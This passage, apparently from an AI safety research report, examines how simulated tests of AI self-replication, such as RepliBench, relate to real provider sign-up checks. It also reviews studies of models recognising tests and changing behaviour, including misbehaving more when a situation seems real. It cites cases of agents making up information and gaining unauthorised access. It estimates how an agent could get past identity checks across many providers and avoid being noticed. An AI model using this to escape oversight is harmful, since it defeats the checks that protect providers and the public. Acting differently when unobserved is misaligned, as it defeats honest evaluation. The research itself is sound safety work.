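*p*(1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

For the agent with *p* = 6.7% and ten attempts, this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent block | Chance of success within ten attempts |
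|---|---|
| 0%, as in a mock that resets | 50% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 7% |

Delays like those at AWS also require the agent to keep running somewhere else while it waits. Obtaining computing power was one of the models' best areas in RepliBench, but with such delays it would depend on persistence, which was one of their worst.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage underestimates the overall chance if one underlying fact decides several stages. Four independent stages with a 60% chance each give an overall chance of 13%, but if all four depend entirely on whether the provider trusts the account, the overall chance is 60%. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns about such interactions, which can make combined scores from separate tasks a poor guide to real-world ability.

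### The case that simulated failure understates it

A single advocate for the opposite view is harder to find, but its premises appear in work on inability arguments. The advice to test the easiest route assumes that an agent would look for that route. *Safety Cases* requires a skilled red team on the same basis, since a strategy the testers missed could succeed where the tested ones failed. AISI also limits its conclusion about banks to models working "without human enablers".

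A test with one simulated provider measures whether an agent can satisfy that provider. A real agent could apply to many and would need only one to accept it. Suppose there are 20 providers and each would accept the agent with a probability of 5%. Whether this average makes success likely depends on how the decisions relate to each other:

| How the 20 providers decide | Chance that at least one accepts |
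|---|---|
| Each accepts independently with a 5% chance | 64% |
| In half of all cases every provider refuses, and in the other half each accepts with a 10% chance | 44% |
| One provider accepts everyone and the other 19 refuse | 100% |

The average acceptance rate is 5% in every row. With 60 providers instead of 20, the 64% would rise to 95%, but the 44% would never go above 50%, because in half of all cases no provider would accept the agent. A benchmark that accurately reproduced the average provider would not show these differences.

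Real providers probably combine all three patterns. Their decisions are partly linked, because cloud companies that authorise the same payment card rely on the same bank. But firms also differ a lot. In the US government's tests, one of the better identity products accepted about 1% of fraudulent documents and another accepted about 14%. A permissive provider helps a large model only if the provider also has suitable GPUs to rent.

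Applying to many providers also creates more chances for someone to notice the agent. If each refusal had a 10% chance of leading someone to trace and stop the agent, the 64% in the table would fall to about 33%.

Human help changes the problem more than extra providers do. An agent working through someone's established account skips the sign-up checks, so its main task becomes persuading that person. RepliBench tested persuasion on simulated people, so the evidence that agents can succeed at this also comes from simulation, and real people may be harder to persuade.

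The AI Village offers some evidence that tests can understate ability. Tekofsky notes that its agents used a very general scaffold and often had to work by clicking on screens, which the early 2025 models did poorly. Agents that failed because of this might have done better through an API. A simulated sign-up that can only be completed by clicking could hide ability in the same way.

METR's argument and the argument about permissive providers could both apply to the same agent at different stages. Trying many providers helps the agent most before it has an account, when a refusal does it little harm. Once it has an account, it depends on keeping that account and the machines it rents, so METR's point about reliability matters more.

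### Models that suspect a test

Some models in RepliBench refused to continue because they recognized that they were in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A score that counts these runs as failures does not distinguish inability from unwillingness.

Scoring by pass@10 reduces this problem when refusals are occasional. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of the runs it takes seriously but refuses in 60% of all runs. Its average success rate falls from 80% to 32%, but its pass@10 is still about 98% if the runs are independent. Occasional refusals therefore can't explain a pass@10 near zero, though a model that refuses every time would also score zero. The average success rates in AISI's *Trends Report* are more sensitive to refusals. Testers could avoid the ambiguity by reporting refusals separately from failed attempts.

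*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how a test's realism affects whether a model recognises it as a test. The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model to simulate the users and software another model interacts with. Petri sometimes gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies, so they studied the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and rebuilt the environment to resemble it.

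In the improved environment, models mentioned less often that they were being tested. When the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks in it, models could hardly distinguish the results from records of AISI's real use of Claude Code. The best model identified the test 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models still recognised the tasks that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In those and related scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The researchers found no sabotage by any model, so the study doesn't show whether realism affects how often it happens.

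Souly and colleagues distinguish between cues in the environment and cues in the task that make a model aware it is being tested. Better error messages and more natural replies can reduce awareness caused by the environment. Awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, because a request to do something dangerous looks like a test however realistic the software is. They argue that this task-based awareness does less damage if the same task would also make the model suspicious in real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports the distinction. In its experiments with open-weight models, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

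For RepliBench, even a perfect copy of a bank's website might not stop a model from suspecting a test, because an instruction to invent an identity document would look just as strange on a real bank's site. Format also matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports a study of 37 open-weight models whose ability to detect tests depended largely on the benchmark's format. Testers can remove some clues, such as the warning in *ClawsBench* that authentication is disabled.

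Evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed:

- In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.
- *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes a more direct intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.
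- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. But it also reports a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects.
- The review describes another 2026 study, in which stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark.

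The result for Kimi K2.5 is the most relevant to replication tests, because refusals lower the score. The experiments on Claude and on covert actions are less relevant because they concern what models choose to do, and RepliBench is meant to measure what models can do. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and recognising a test is distinct from acting on it. A RepliBench task about forged identity documents may still look to a model like a safety test.

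Test awareness also varies widely between models. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results from Neo Research in which Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning. A future model that reasons better might recognise tests more often, so a lower replication score wouldn't necessarily mean that it was less capable.

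Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. On 31 December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was working on the live internet in the AI Village when it referred to the date "in this simulation". Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the agents more often assumed they were in training or a test. Moving a test to live services therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them as real. A model that wrongly believes its actions affect nobody outside the test could be more willing to take harmful actions, or it could refuse a task it would otherwise have done.

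### Ways to narrow the gap

Testers can bring simulated results closer to what a live service would do in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they miss.

| Method | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces of real sign-ups | Handling volunteers' personal data, and recording again when the service changes | Decisions about applicants unlike the volunteers |
| Injected holds and delays | Longer runs or a simulated clock | How often the real provider holds or refuses anyone |
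| Provider-run tests with consent | The provider's staff time, and an agreement on secrecy | Providers that decline to take part |
| Supervised live trials | Constant human attention, and risk to outsiders | Uncommon outcomes, because there are few attempts |

Roboticists use versions of the first two methods. Liu and colleagues recommend adapting grounding, which corrects a simulator using real-world observations, and domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings so that an agent faces a range of conditions. For language-model agents, they suggest varying the rate of timeouts, making retries unpredictable and sending incomplete replies.

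Grounding a simulator in recorded traces works well where the reply depends mainly on the request, as the simulator built from real calls to Lark showed. But a recorded sign-up contains the provider's reply to one person with one history. An emulator built from it could reproduce the pages and the waiting time, but it would have to guess what the provider would decide about an agent with no history. Recording refused applications as well as accepted ones would help, if the volunteers agreed.

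When a provider's refusal rate is unknown, a tester can use injected holds to work out how high it would have to be to keep an agent's success rate below a dangerous level. Suppose an agent completes a simulated sign-up correctly 60% of the time, and the tester considers an overall success rate above 10% dangerous. The provider would then have to accept fewer than about one in six of the agent's completed applications (0.1 / 0.6). A fraud specialist may be able to judge whether that is plausible without revealing how the provider decides.

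Holds and delays would be more informative in a test that connects all the stages, because a delay in one stage would then affect the next. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work. It describes ControlArena, which simulates the inside of an AI laboratory with realistic security measures, as a first step. ControlArena should help most with tests of stealing model weights, but it wouldn't reproduce a bank's or a cloud company's decision about a new customer.

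A provider can supply that decision by running an agent's application through its own system, but the result would apply only to that company. Companies that volunteer may be the ones most confident in their checks, while an agent looking for a way in would benefit from the least careful ones. A refusal by one strict provider would barely change the calculation about 20 providers, but an acceptance would be more informative because an agent needs only one provider to accept it.

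Live trials require people to watch the agents and intervene. In the AI Village, the organisers stepped in to prevent agents from misleading an experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make up information and then did so. Even a large review can miss incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems, and later found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had overlooked.

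Supervision limits the number of attempts, and a few failures are only weak evidence that an agent can't succeed. If an agent fails ten independent live sign-ups, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate of 6.7%, which would give a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10), would take 44 failures in a row. Those 44 applications might not be independent on a live service, because the provider could recognise later ones from earlier ones.
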